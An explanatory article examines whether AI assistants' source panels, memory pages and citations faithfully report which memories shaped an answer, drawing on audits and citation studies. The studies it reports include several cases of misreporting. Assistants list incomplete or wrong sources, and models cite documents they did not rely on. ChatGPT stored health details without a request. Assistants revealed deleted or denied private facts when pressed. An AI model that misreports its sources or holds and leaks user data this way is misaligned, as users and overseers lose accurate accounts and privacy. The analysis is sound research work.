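# Whether explanations of how an AI system used its memory can be trusted

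## How a memory reaches an answer, and what an explanation of it claims

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on large language models, programs that write text piece by piece based on the text they receive. The model itself carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. It works from its *context*, all the text the surrounding system gives it when it writes an answer. Until recently, the context held little more than the current conversation. Assistants with memory features store facts about a user or a task outside the model and make them available in later conversations. OpenAI launched the feature in ChatGPT in April 2024, and *What We Risk When AI Systems Remember* (Ireri, 2025) dates the first versions from Google and Anthropic to February and August 2025.

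Users often cannot see which stored facts went into an answer. Some assistants explain an answer by listing sources beneath it or citing them in the text, and some display the reasoning that the model wrote before answering. A user can also ask the model why it answered as it did. Researchers can delete a memory to see whether the answer changes, or examine the model's internal activity. Any of these explanations can sound convincing, but whether they identify the memories that shaped the answer depends on how the system carries a memory from one conversation into another and on what a person means by saying that an assistant "used" it.

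### From one conversation to the next

An assistant has to save a memory before it can use it. In ChatGPT's original design, the model did this during the conversation by calling a tool that saved a short note. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 of these notes, donated by 80 people who had obtained their ChatGPT data under EU data protection law. A search for phrases such as "remember" or "note that" found an explicit request behind only 4 percent of the notes. The search could miss requests worded differently, though hardly enough to change the overall result. About 84 percent of the notes rested directly on what the user had said. Health information was stored for 35 percent of the participants, although OpenAI's policy was to keep such information only on request.

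The assistant's notes change over time. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a company post from June 2026, describes a background process that goes through many past chats and writes an up-to-date picture of the user. After a trip, for example, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July becomes a note that the user went. *Learning to Remember*, a survey of research systems by Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), describes compressing, merging duplicates, settling conflicts and discarding as part of the normal maintenance of a memory store. This makes explanation harder, because one sentence in a synthesised summary can draw on a dozen chats and match none of them. Naming a single chat as its source is then a simplification.

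A large memory store will not fit into the model's context, so the system has to select which records to include. This step is called *retrieval*. The usual method turns each stored record, and the new question, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts on similar subjects get similar numbers, and the system pastes the records nearest to the question into the context. In *Keep It InMind*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) describe a weakness of this method. The system selects the records before the model, the only component with any knowledge of the world, has read anything. They built 125 tasks in which a personal fact should change the answer to a question that looks unrelated to it. In one, the user has a tree-nut allergy and later asks for a macaron recipe. Macarons contain almond flour, but the allergy record and the recipe request share no topic that an embedding would pick up.

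The six memory systems tested could repeat the stored facts in 76 to 100 percent of cases when asked directly. When the question was indirect, the decisive fact reached the context in only 0.8 to 12 percent of cases, depending on the system and the embedding. When the fact was placed in the context by hand, the same model applied it 84 percent of the time. One OpenAI model both wrote and graded the answers, and the systems came from research and open-source projects. The exact figures may therefore not carry over to commercial assistants, but the gap is too wide for these limitations to explain.

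An assistant can avoid the search by keeping a short profile of the user permanently in the context. Li and colleagues tried this with a plain text file of at most 200 lines and got 68.8 percent. Deployed assistants often combine a standing profile with a search. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT looks for relevant personal context when this is likely to improve a response, rather than searching the user's history every time. The page adds that the model can use a remembered location or dietary preference to word a web search for restaurants, in which case the memory affects the search results before the model starts writing the answer.

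The model then writes its answer, taking in the question, the memories and any search results together as one body of text. Nothing during ordinary generation records which passage mattered for which sentence. This is the main reason memory use is hard to explain. Storage and retrieval are separate software operations that an engineer can log, but influence on the wording of an answer arises inside the model, so someone has to infer or measure it.

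Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, put the whole path into a causal model: the store determines what the system retrieves, and only what it retrieves can affect the output. For a memory m, a question q and surrounding circumstances c (the type of task, for instance), they derive

U(m | q, c) = P(m ∈ R | q, c) × U_R(m | q, c).

Here U is the effect of memory m on task performance, P is the probability that m is in the retrieved set R, and U_R is m's effect once it is there. An effect of zero can therefore mean that the memory is useless or that the system never retrieved it. The second case is common. In two standard benchmarks, retrieval missed 54 and 67 percent of the memories that the questions required. Random changes to the store left the retrieved context unchanged 52.2 percent of the time.

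### Memory in the weights

A language model also has a kind of memory that it acquires in training. Training adjusts the model's numerical parameters, called *weights*, until the model predicts text well. In the process, the weights absorb a great deal of information, some of it about identifiable people. KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Disclosure*, stress that a model need not hold a personal fact as a discrete record with an address, as a database does. Nobody can open the weights, read them and delete a line, as a user can with a list of saved memories. Han and colleagues, who approach the question from engineering, likewise judge that stores outside the model give the best support for tracing where a memory came from and proving its deletion, and that memory inside the model gives the weakest.

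The two kinds can overlap. *Dual-Layer Agentic Memory with Fast Write Routing and Slow Consolidation* (2026) presents a system that periodically trains its stored memories into the model's own weights. On personal ChatGPT accounts, OpenAI may use chats and remembered information to improve its models unless the user turns the setting off. A fact trained into the weights could affect an answer without being retrieved, and the equation above would not cover that effect.

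### A restaurant recommendation

Suppose a user asks an assistant to suggest somewhere for dinner and gets a list made up entirely of gluten-free places. The assistant holds three relevant memories:

- A, a saved memory that the user has a diagnosis of coeliac disease, an immune reaction to gluten
- B, a past chat in which the user asked for gluten-free recipes
- C, the user's home city

The source panel, the part of the interface that lists memories said to have contributed, shows only B.

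To most people the panel will look about right. Someone who asked for gluten-free recipes gets gluten-free restaurants. But "the assistant used this memory" can mean any of four things:

- The assistant stored it.
- The assistant retrieved it, so that it was in the context when the model wrote the answer.
- It changed the answer, in the sense that it did some of the work of making the answer what it was.
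- The answer would have differed without it, everything else in the store staying as it was.

Three different processes could have produced the same list and panel. In the table, "the answer" means the fact that every restaurant on the list is gluten-free.

| What happened | Memory | Stored | Retrieved | Changed the answer | Answer would have differed without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The search finds B and misses A | A | yes | no | no | no |
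| | B | yes | yes | yes | no, because A would take its place |
| Both reach the context, and either would be enough | A | yes | yes | yes | no |
| | B | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Both reach the context, but only the diagnosis is strong enough to exclude ordinary restaurants | A | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| | B | yes | yes | no | no |

Each of these is plausible. A request for dinner may well be more similar to a chat about recipes than to a medical note, in which case a similarity search would return B and not A. A memory can also reach the context and have no effect. Li and colleagues' model failed to apply the decisive fact in 16 percent of tasks even when that fact was in its context.

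The last two claims differ because either of two memories can be enough to produce the same answer. *ConMem* (2026), a method for probing the effects of a memory, compares an answer written without access to a memory to one written with it. That comparison would show an effect for both the diagnosis and the recipe chat if each were added alone to an empty context, but no effect for either if it alone were deleted from the full store. Deleting a memory can also change an answer to which that memory contributed nothing. For example, if a useless note about the user's car takes the last free place in the context, deleting it lets in another memory, which may change the answer.

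Whether a memory explains an answer also depends on which feature of the answer needs explaining. The home city probably determines where the restaurants are but has no bearing on why they are gluten-free. Models also vary their wording from run to run, so a difference between two lists of restaurants is weak evidence that a memory affected the answer. For this reason, *ConMem* checks whether the model really used the memory separately from judging which answer is better.

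An answer that fits a memory is also weak evidence that the model used it. A simple search over past chats, one of Li and colleagues' baselines, put the decisive fact in the model's context in 0.8 percent of the indirect tasks, yet the grader found that 9.6 percent of the answers took proper account of it. Unless the grader erred, about eleven of the 125 answers suited a fact the model had not seen. A careful general answer can do this, for example by warning every user about nuts.

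Users may not be able to check even the first of the four claims. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of commercial assistants, found that asking about one personal attribute at a time revealed on average 21.2 percent more stored information than the visible memory pages did.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly reports what produced the output, and *plausible* if people find it convincing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on separating the two. They argue that people should not be asked to judge faithfulness by eye, since anyone who could do so would already understand the model and not need the explanation. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users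 would do better with those highlights, even though they have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. In the restaurant case, the panel is plausible whichever history is true.

Whether the panel is faithful depends on which of the four claims it makes. As a list of the memories that made the restaurants gluten-free, it is correct in the first history, half correct in the second and wrong in the third. As a list of everything retrieved, it is incomplete whenever the home city was also in the context. As a list of the memories without which the user would have seen ordinary restaurants, it is wrong in all three histories.

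In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) make the general argument that faithfulness is a form of accuracy, that accuracy needs a definite claim, and that the common forms of explanation leave their claim undefined. They prove that established tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. The *sufficiency* test keeps only the parts of the input that the explanation names and checks whether the output stays the same. The *comprehensiveness* test deletes those parts and checks whether the output changes. In the second history, a panel listing only B passes the sufficiency test, because the recipe chat alone produces a gluten-free list, but fails the comprehensiveness test, because the diagnosis also produces one. Their analysis covers prediction models and explanations that score or select parts of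 an input. A source panel selects some of the texts in the context, which is similar enough for the argument to apply.

Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies what it explains, so some input will always expose a discrepancy, and Jacovi and Goldberg think a strictly faithful explanation will probably never be found. They ask instead for a way to say when a method is faithful enough for practical use, for a given task or kind of input. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness with respect to a particular model, a set of interventions on the input, and a stated margin of error. For the assistant, a panel that listed A and B would be closer to the truth in the second history than one that listed only B, and a panel right for nine answers in ten is better than one right for five.

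An explanation is *misleading* if it leads its reader to a false belief about what produced the output. Unfaithful explanations often do this, as Sun (2026) warns in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, but accurate ones can too. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, studied systems in which one component selects words from a text and another makes a prediction from those words alone. The selection accurately records what the predictor received. Nothing in the design prevents the predictor from relying on the words' positions, though readers naturally suppose that their meaning decided the prediction. A separate program that saw only the positions could guess one system's verdicts on film reviews 69 percent of the time, against 50 percent by chance, although this does not prove that the predictor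 relied on them. Users could make the same mistake with a panel that accurately lists what the assistant retrieved, if they take it for a list of causes.

A *deceptive* explanation is a misleading one that the system gives because it misleads. Calling an explanation deceptive is a much stronger claim than calling it misleading. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out that deceptive behaviour can do practical harm even when the model has no intent to deceive.

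## What assistants show users about the memories they used

OpenAI added a source panel to ChatGPT on 5 May 2026, two years after it added memory. The launch post, *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), describes the panel as a view of the context behind a personalised answer. The panel can appear below such an answer under the label "Sources". It can list past chats, saved memories, files, emails from a connected account, and custom instructions (standing directions the user has written for the assistant). The user can open an item, mark it as irrelevant and in some cases correct or delete it. People who receive a shared link to the conversation see the answer without its sources.

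OpenAI warns that the panel may not show every factor that shaped an answer. For instance, it might show some of the most relevant past chats but not all the chats that ChatGPT searched and referenced. In the restaurant case, the diagnosis could therefore have reached ChatGPT's context even though the panel lists only the recipe chat.

It is also unclear whether a listed memory changed the answer or was only retrieved. The launch post refers to context that ChatGPT "used", and OpenAI's help page refers to information that "contributed to personalization". Either phrase could have either meaning, and neither document explains how ChatGPT chooses what to list. A cautious reader would treat the panel as an incomplete list of what the system retrieved.

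The memory summary, introduced in June 2026, describes what ChatGPT may draw on in general rather than for a particular question. It is the part of the background synthesis that users can see. According to OpenAI, the summary may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or from sources that ChatGPT does not display individually. OpenAI suggests asking the model for anything more specific.

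### Hiding, deleting and switching off

A user who finds a wrong or unwelcome memory can use several controls. These are easy to confuse, and none of them removes everything. The table is based on OpenAI's help page.

| Action in ChatGPT | What it does | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't mention this again" | Reduces future references to the information | The chat, file or email that the information came from |
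| Deleting a saved memory | Stops ChatGPT using that memory for personalisation | Mentions of the same fact in past chats, and possibly a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days |
| Deleting a chat | Removes the conversation | Any separate saved memory that ChatGPT made from it |
| Turning Memory off | Stops personalisation from memory | Past chats, from which ChatGPT may form new memories if the user turns Memory on again |
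| "Delete and turn off memory" | Deletes the information shown in the summary and turns Memory off | Past chats |

Suppose the coeliac diagnosis turns out to be mistaken, and the user wants ordinary restaurants again. The user deletes the recipe chat because the panel shows it, but the saved memory of the diagnosis remains, so the next list may well be gluten-free too. OpenAI tells users who want to remove a fact completely to delete both the saved memory and the chat in which they first shared it, and then to clear the fact from the memory summary, other chats (including archived ones), stored files and connected apps. Even with Memory off, OpenAI reserves the right to make limited use of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

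"Don't mention this again" is the hardest of these controls to interpret, because an assistant can use a fact without mentioning it. For example, it can list only gluten-free restaurants without using the word "gluten". If the control suppressed only the mention, the fact would still shape answers, but the user would have no sign of it. OpenAI describes the control as a change to personalisation, which suggests that it does more than that, but the company promises only fewer references to the information, not that it will stop influencing answers.

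### Gemini, Claude and Copilot

Google's assistant, Gemini, has a label for answers that use facts the user has asked it to save. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* says that "Your saved info" usually appears among the sources at the bottom of such an answer, but that Gemini may occasionally display the label incorrectly. Users can therefore be told that saved facts contributed to an answer when they did not. OpenAI admits to a different weakness in ChatGPT, whose panel may leave out a memory that mattered.

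Users can ask Gemini whether it used their past chats. 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Past Chats’ personalization to free users* (2026) gives the example "Did you use any info from past chats". The reply is text the model generates, not a log entry. For connected apps such as Gmail, Google promises only that Gemini "will try to reference or explain" what it used.

Gemini also has a "Try without personalization" button that regenerates an answer without the personal information. Comparing the two answers gives the user a rough idea of whether that information mattered, but it can't isolate the effect of one memory, and some of the difference will be ordinary variation between runs. According to Google's help page, removing a fact takes two steps, disconnecting the app that contains it and deleting the past chats that mention it, because Gemini may otherwise find the fact in whichever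 source remains.

Claude has separate functions for chat search and memory. When Claude searches past chats, the search appears as a visible step in the conversation, and the answer includes citations that link to the original chats. Memory is a list of topics that the user can read, edit and delete. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* says that everything Claude remembers is on this list, which is a stronger claim than OpenAI makes for its summary. However, the documentation doesn't describe any citations for the topics Claude draws on in a particular answer, so users have to guess which ones it used.

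Anthropic explains in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* (August 2026) that Claude does not save health information and other sensitive subjects unless the user opts in. A user with coeliac disease who has not opted in should therefore not see the diagnosis on the list of saved memories. On a paid plan, a search could still find the user's old chat about gluten-free recipes.

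Deleting a conversation in Claude no longer removes the memories Claude made from it. Under the previous design, Anthropic removed deleted conversations from the memory summary within 24 hours, so someone who knows only the old rule would now be wrong. Pausing memory can also confuse people who use more than one assistant. Claude never forms memories from conversations held while its memory is paused, but ChatGPT may form memories from any chat still in the history once the user turns Memory back on.

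In Hindustan Times' *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn't Always a Good Thing*, Microsoft says that Copilot users can update or delete specific memories, delete all of them, or turn memory off. These options let users control what Copilot remembers, but don't show them which memories went into an answer.

### How much of the store users can see

All of these displays rely on the company to report accurately what the assistant has stored. *FORGETMENOT*, published in November 2026 by researchers at the University of California, Irvine and the University of Alabama, tested those reports from outside the companies by auditing free accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika in June and July 2026.

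The researchers invented two people and gave each of them values for 83 personal attributes, from diet and home address to bankruptcy and self-harm. They chose uncommon values so that an assistant that produced one would probably have got it from the account rather than from general knowledge. They then held conversations as these people. In the ordinary version, the facts came up during everyday tasks, and the user never asked the assistant to remember anything. In the second version, the user pasted in a text that happened to contain phrases such as "remember", then asked for help with it. The audit, including the questioning that followed, ran to about 3,800 sessions and 60,000 turns.

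To measure visibility, the researchers deleted the chat history but kept the assistant's persistent memory. They looked at the memory page, asked "What do you remember about me?", and then asked about each attribute separately. The table shows the share of the 83 attributes that each method revealed after the ordinary conversations. The averages in the first three columns and most of the attribute-by-attribute figures are simple calculations from the published results.

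| Assistant | Memory page | General question | One attribute at a time | Gap between page and attribute questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 31.3% | 71.1% | 31.3 points |
| Gemini | 0% | 16.9% | 30.1% | 30.1 points |
| Copilot | 0% | 18.1% | 34.9% | 34.9 points |
| Claude | 25.3% | 6.0% | 25.3% | 0 points |
| Replika | 38.6% | 42.2% | 48.2% | 9.6 points |
| Average | 20.7% | 22.9% | 41.9% | 21.2 points |

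The paper's abstract gives the gap as around 20 percent, while the body describes it both as 20 percent less than the total stored and as 21.2 percent more than the visible memory. The results tables show that 21.2 is a difference in percentage points. The relative gap is much larger, since the attribute questions revealed about twice as much as the memory pages did. The 21.2 figure also compares the memory pages only with the attribute questions, not with everything stored. Counting every attribute that any of the three methods found raises the average to 48.9 percent and the gap to about 28 points.

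The average also combines two different situations. Gemini and Copilot showed none of the attributes on a memory page after the ordinary conversations, so their whole score counts as a gap. ChatGPT's page was well filled, but it still disclosed many attributes that were not on it. Claude's gap was zero because the counts were equal, but the lists were not identical. The three methods together found 31.3 percent of the attributes in Claude, so a few were missing from its page as well. With the pasted texts, the average gap grew to 25.5 points. The texts also led the assistants to store more, with the largest increase in Copilot, from 39.8 to 65.1 percent of the attributes.

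The general question also worked poorly, though it is the obvious one for a user to ask and OpenAI recommends it. In ChatGPT, it revealed fewer than half of the attributes that specific questions did, so a user would have to know what to ask about to find the rest.

### What remained after deletion

The researchers then deleted both the chats and the stored memories using the controls available to users, waited 48 hours and asked again. Across all types of question and both kinds of conversation, *FORGETMENOT* reports that ChatGPT still gave the planted value in 17.8 percent of its replies, Replika in 15.4, Copilot in 10.4, Gemini in 3.7 and Claude in 2.1. ChatGPT repeated, among other things, an invented person's ulcerative colitis, drug use and estrangement from their parents.

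When the researchers had deleted only the chats, ChatGPT gave the planted value in 35.0 percent of its replies to direct questions about attributes from the ordinary conversations, compared with 26.7 percent after full deletion. Copilot's rate for these attributes barely changed, from 24.8 to 23.8 percent, but its rate for the pasted texts fell from 33.3 to 1.9 percent. The researchers do not explain why the same control had such different effects in the two cases.

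Some of the leakage may be due to delays in deletion. OpenAI warns that deletions take time to propagate, and when a user turns off the setting that lets ChatGPT refer to past chats, the company may take up to 30 days to delete what ChatGPT remembered from them. The 48-hour wait was short by comparison. The researchers cleared ChatGPT's chats and its list of saved memories, but they do not mention the memory summary, which OpenAI's instructions for complete removal include. OpenAI was extending the new memory system to free accounts during those weeks, so some of what ChatGPT repeated could have come from the summary. In Gemini, the researchers could delete only the chats because the option to delete all memories was unavailable. Gemini's low score therefore does not show that this option works.

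A user who presses every delete button they can find and still hears the assistant repeat their diagnosis two days later has good reason to distrust the buttons. But the audit doesn't show whether the fault was slow deletion or no deletion at all. Repeating the audit 31 days after the user pressed delete would largely settle that.

### What a planted value proves

An answer that contains a planted value does not by itself prove that the assistant had the value in a hidden memory, although it proves something close to that.

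One alternative is a lucky guess, which is unlikely for an unusual street address or a rare illness but less so for gender or marital status, which have few possible values. After deletion, Claude gave the planted value in 0.6 percent of replies to direct questions about the ordinary conversations, and Gemini never did, so at least these two models rarely guess right. The 0.6 percent is also within the grading error, since the language model that graded the replies was 99 percent accurate against human labels. A model more willing to guess could be right more often. Testing each assistant on a fresh account with no exposure to the invented person would measure how often it guesses right.

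Questioning the assistant could also make a value available to it again. Once the assistant discloses a fact, that fact is part of the new conversation, and if memory is switched on, the assistant may save it or find it there later. The researchers repeated each configuration three times, so unless they cleared the account between runs, the assistant could draw on a fact it had disclosed in an earlier run.

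Even when the value must have come from the account, its location is unknown. It might be in a separate store that users cannot see, in a profile synthesised from old chats, or in a search index that still contains a conversation the user has deleted. *FORGETMENOT* classes anything that the user's controls do not reach as internal memory, which is reasonable from the user's side but gives little information about the design. It is safe to conclude that information from the account remained available to the assistant after it had disappeared from view, and therefore that the memory page is incomplete, but not that a company keeps a second, secret list.

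An assistant's failure to reveal a detail proves even less about what it has stored. Copilot denied having one invented user's date of birth when asked directly, then gave it in response to a more manipulative prompt. Replika never gave the legal name in reply to direct questions, but did so 75 percent of the time when the researchers added urgency or a cover story. The audit's storage figures are therefore more likely too low than too high.

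An assistant can repeat a fact on demand even if that fact shaped none of its other answers. The audit's closest test of whether memory shapes other output was a small one in which Gemini sent emails for the user. In 31.9 percent of cases, the email contained a planted value that appeared nowhere in the current conversation, so memory did enter the output, and the recipient saw it. The researchers designed the prompts to draw this information out, so the rate doesn't show how often this happens in everyday email.

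### When the panel and the logs disagree

Companies that build on language models often log each document their software fetches for the model, so that engineers can trace a bad answer back to what the model received. When OpenAI launched the Sources panel, VentureBeat warned that it would give these companies a second, admittedly incomplete account of the same events. If that account conflicts with the logs after something goes wrong, an investigator has to decide which one to believe.

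The log and the panel can conflict without either being false. If the log shows that the company's software supplied a document that the panel omits, the panel may have left it out for brevity or because it did not affect the answer. If the panel lists a past chat that the log lacks, ChatGPT may have taken the chat from its own memory, which the company's software never handled, or the panel may be wrong. Someone with only these two records cannot tell which explanation is correct.

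VentureBeat calls the panel "model-reported context", which would make it the model's own account of what it used. That may be right, but OpenAI has not said whether the model writes the list or ordinary software fills it in from retrieval records. If the model writes it, the list could include a chat that the system never retrieved. A list that software copies from a log should not contain that error, though it could be incomplete.

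VentureBeat advises companies to decide in advance which record to treat as the source of truth. The log should be that record for what the company's own software retrieved, since the software wrote it at the time. The panel may be the only evidence the company has of what ChatGPT added from its own memory. Neither record establishes which of the retrieved texts changed the answer. Malcolm Harkins, chief trust and security officer at the security firm HiddenLayer, told VentureBeat that the panel was "directionally useful but insufficient on its own", which seems about right.

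### The case for a partial panel

A memory panel with known gaps can still help users catch memories that are stale or about somebody else, as they often are. The Hindustan Times article describes a parent who asks about a child's ADHD symptoms and weeks later gets productivity advice suited to someone with attention difficulties, and a runner who has torn a knee ligament and still gets meal plans for marathon training. Joshua Joseph, chief AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, keeps memory turned off. He says that it "definitely impacts results" and that nobody really knows how much.

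A panel that lists the ADHD chat lets the parent act on it, even if the list is incomplete. To correct an error, a user needs to see only the wrong memory, and it hardly matters how many accurate ones are missing. The correction also carries over to later conversations, so seeing the memory once can prevent many bad answers. A complete list of everything ChatGPT searched might include dozens of chats, and few people would read it.

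Users cannot infer from a partial panel that a memory missing from the list played no part. If ChatGPT shows the most relevant chats, it will tend to show the ones a user would have guessed anyway. The article gives the example of someone who mentions money worries in passing and later gets career advice that leans towards better-paid jobs. A ranking by relevance could leave out that remark because it was made in a chat about something else, even though it is the source the user would most need to see.

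## Whether a cited memory is the one that was used

A citation is more specific than a source panel because it attributes one statement to one source. When Claude searches past chats, for example, its answer links to the chats it found, and a user can open a link to see whether the chat supports the answer. That check is useful, but it can't establish where the model got the statement, because a model can take a fact from somewhere else and cite a chat that also contains it.

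### How a model attaches a citation

Most research on citations concerns *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which a system fetches documents and places them in the model's context. Retrieved memories reach a model in the same way, so the findings should carry over at least in part. The system usually numbers the documents and tells the model to cite its source by number after each statement. The model generates these numbers the same way it generates the rest of its text. Software can check that a document with the cited number exists, but it has no record of which document the model relied on.

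In other designs, the model writes an answer without citations and a second search looks for documents that support it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) points out that such citations cannot reflect how the model reached the answer, because the model had finished answering before the search began.

Wallat and colleagues call a citation *correct* if the source supports the statement. For the citation to be *faithful*, the source must also have been among the documents retrieved and have had a causal effect on the statement. Suppose a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a document that says so. The citation is correct. But if the model took the answer from its weights and then picked a document that agreed, the citation is unfaithful, although the reader sees the same text. They call this way of choosing a citation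 *post-rationalisation*.

Their definition is stricter than the usual one for explanations, which requires only a correct report of what produced the output. Suppose an assistant reads an old request for gluten-free recipes, concludes that the user has coeliac disease, and cites the request. The citation identifies the real cause but fails Wallat's test, because asking for recipes doesn't establish a diagnosis. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates causing from supporting for this reason, noting that a false memory can cause an action without supporting anything. A citation that identifies the cause is useful to a user who wants to know where a mistake came from, even though it doesn't support the assistant's conclusion.

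Many citations do not even support the claims they are attached to. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) checked the citations in reports written by 14 models. For 12 of the models, more than 94 percent of the links worked, and the pages were usually on the right topic. But scores for whether the page supported the specific claim ranged from 24 to 77 percent.

### Planting a phrase in the wrong document

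Testing faithfulness is harder, because a faithful and an unfaithful citation can look identical. Wallat and colleagues tested it by altering the documents. They used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained for RAG, and gave it real user questions with five Wikipedia passages each.

The model first answered a question with citations. The researchers then appended a short cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to a different document and asked the question again with the altered document in the context. A bare phrase at the end of an unrelated text gives a careful reader no reason to cite that text. If the model cited the altered document for the phrase, the researchers took this as a sign of post-rationalisation.

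The model cited the altered document in 12 percent of cases when the document came from a random source, 57 percent when the model had judged it relevant but had not cited it, and 55 percent when the model had cited it for something else.

The paper's abstract uses the highest of these rates to claim that up to 57 percent of citations lack faithfulness, which goes beyond what the experiment measured. The 57 percent is how often one model cited a document with planted text, under the condition, out of three, that most encouraged it to. The documents behind the model's original citations had no planted text, and the experiment didn't measure how many of those citations were unfaithful. The sample was also fairly small. The model repeated the original phrase in only 63 to 70 percent of its new answers, and the 12 percent figure counts only those. If the 57 percent was calculated the same way,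 it is based on fewer than 500 answers.

Command R+ could also cite several documents for one phrase, so some of the 57 percent may be cases where the model cited the altered document alongside the original. The test also assumes that the insertion does not change how the model produces its answer. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge this assumption but did not check it.

### Tests since 2024

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a control, which was how often the model would have cited the altered document without the planted words. For relevant but uncited documents, that rate is essentially zero. Removing the planted words restores the original context exactly, so a model that always chooses the most likely next word gives its original answer, which did not cite the document. The raw rate for this condition therefore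 needs no correction.

When the model had already cited a document elsewhere in its answer, it cited the altered version in 79 to 90 percent of cases, if any citation of that document counts. It did so in 100 percent of cases in the control, which lacked the planted words, so the high rate can't be attributed to them. The effect falls to between 11 and 20 percent when only citations attached to the right sentence count. Wallat's 55 percent comes from documents of this kind, so it depends heavily on how strictly the researchers matched citations to phrases.

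Khan and Bhuyan used a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and required exactly one citation per sentence, so the model could cite the altered document only by dropping its original citation. When the altered document was relevant but had not been cited, the model switched to it in 14.0, 9.1 and 14.8 percent of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 2.9 percent on a set based on other web pages. They describe the Wikipedia results as one citation in seven, though 145 of 1,123 is closer to one in eight. In one case, the model had correctly cited an article on Heath Ledger for the statement that he played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. After the researchers added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead.

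Khan and Bhuyan raise another possible explanation. The planted words are in the altered document, so a model told to answer from the documents could be following instructions when it cites them. They did not check by hand how often this applies. This explanation seems to fit the Joker case poorly, because the planted words there break off before naming the role. Under either explanation, the citation shows where the answer's words appear, and a user who opens the source will find them there and be reassured.

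Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents built from the same model by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Two switched citations about as often as the original model, and the third did so slightly more often on the web questions. The test could reliably detect only changes of about seven percentage points or more, so it doesn't rule out a small improvement. The lack of a large one is unsurprising, since the training rewarded correct answers and never checked the citations. However, the researchers gave every agent a fixed set of passages, and the agents might cite differently when they search for themselves.

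van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside another small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave it each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, then copied parts of its internal activity from one run into the other to see what made it start a citation. Much depended on whether the same name appeared in the document and in the question, such as "Uganda" in a question about its capital. The model's internal state at the point where it gave the answer mattered less than they had expected. They suggest that the model may decide whether to cite by a process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer. They did not trace how the model produced the answer, so the separation remains a hypothesis, but a citing process that looks for matching names would explain why planted words attract citations.

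An answer can also depend on sources that it does not cite. In an example from *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026), a model was asked whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, and it cited the two right documents. When the researchers removed the ten retrieved documents one at a time, seven uncited documents counted as influential and one of the two cited documents did not. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a document counted as influential if removing it changed the output at least as much as the median removal did. About half of the documents would normally meet that threshold, whatever the model relied on. The average change was 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1, which suggests that the model rewrote nearly everything after almost any removal.

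### Citing a personal memory

The planting tests used public facts, such as who played the Joker, which a model may well know from training. A model is much less likely to have learned a private user's allergy from training, so when an assistant mentions the allergy, the information probably came from the context. In this respect, citations of personal memories should be more trustworthy than citations of encyclopedia articles.

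The context may mention the allergy several times, in a saved memory, an old chat, a standing profile and the current conversation. The model may cite one of these and take the fact from another. In the restaurant case, a citation of the recipe chat would correctly support the statement that the user has looked for gluten-free food, even if the model had chosen every restaurant on the list because of the saved diagnosis.

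Xu, Li and Xu (2026), in *Delivered, Not Used*, studied 8,000 recorded runs of coding agents, which are AI systems that carry out programming tasks in many steps. They had a language model compare each delivered memory with what the agent already had in view, then check the agent's later steps for signs of use. The runs covered three memory systems, and in two of them, most deliveries repeated information that the agent could still see elsewhere in its context. An action that fits a delivered memory is therefore poor evidence that the agent used that memory.

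Most of the delivered memories were irrelevant to the task, and 51 to 80 percent of the relevant ones went unused, depending on the system. If a source list had named every relevant memory the agent received, users who read it as a list of what the agent had used would have been wrong about most of them. However, Xu and colleagues based these figures on judgements from the record. They did not rerun the tasks without each memory, and a memory could have affected a decision without leaving a visible sign. Chat assistants may also use a larger share of what they retrieve, since a note about a user's diet is easier to apply than advice on repairing software.

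### Where the memory itself came from

Even a faithful citation may not explain why the memory exists. A user who learns that the saved diagnosis produced the gluten-free list may still want to know why the assistant saved that diagnosis. That is a question about the memory's *provenance*, the record of where it came from and how it changed.

Dash and colleagues could trace each of ChatGPT's original notes back to the message that triggered it, using data that participants obtained from OpenAI. The notes came from 65 of the 80 participants; the other 15 had none. ChatGPT had saved nearly all the notes without a detected request. The researchers then compared them with what the users had written.

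Their finding that 84 percent of the notes rest directly on what users said is based on word overlap. The figure is the average share of a note's words that also appear somewhere in the user's history. When the researchers compared the notes only with the messages that triggered them, the overlap was 47 percent. Adding the user's earlier messages from the same conversation raised it to 63 percent, adding earlier notes from that conversation raised it to 70 percent, and adding notes from past conversations raised it to 84 percent. Because the comparison included earlier notes, one note could count as support for a later one even if both were wrong. A link to the triggering message would have missed much of the material in a typical note.

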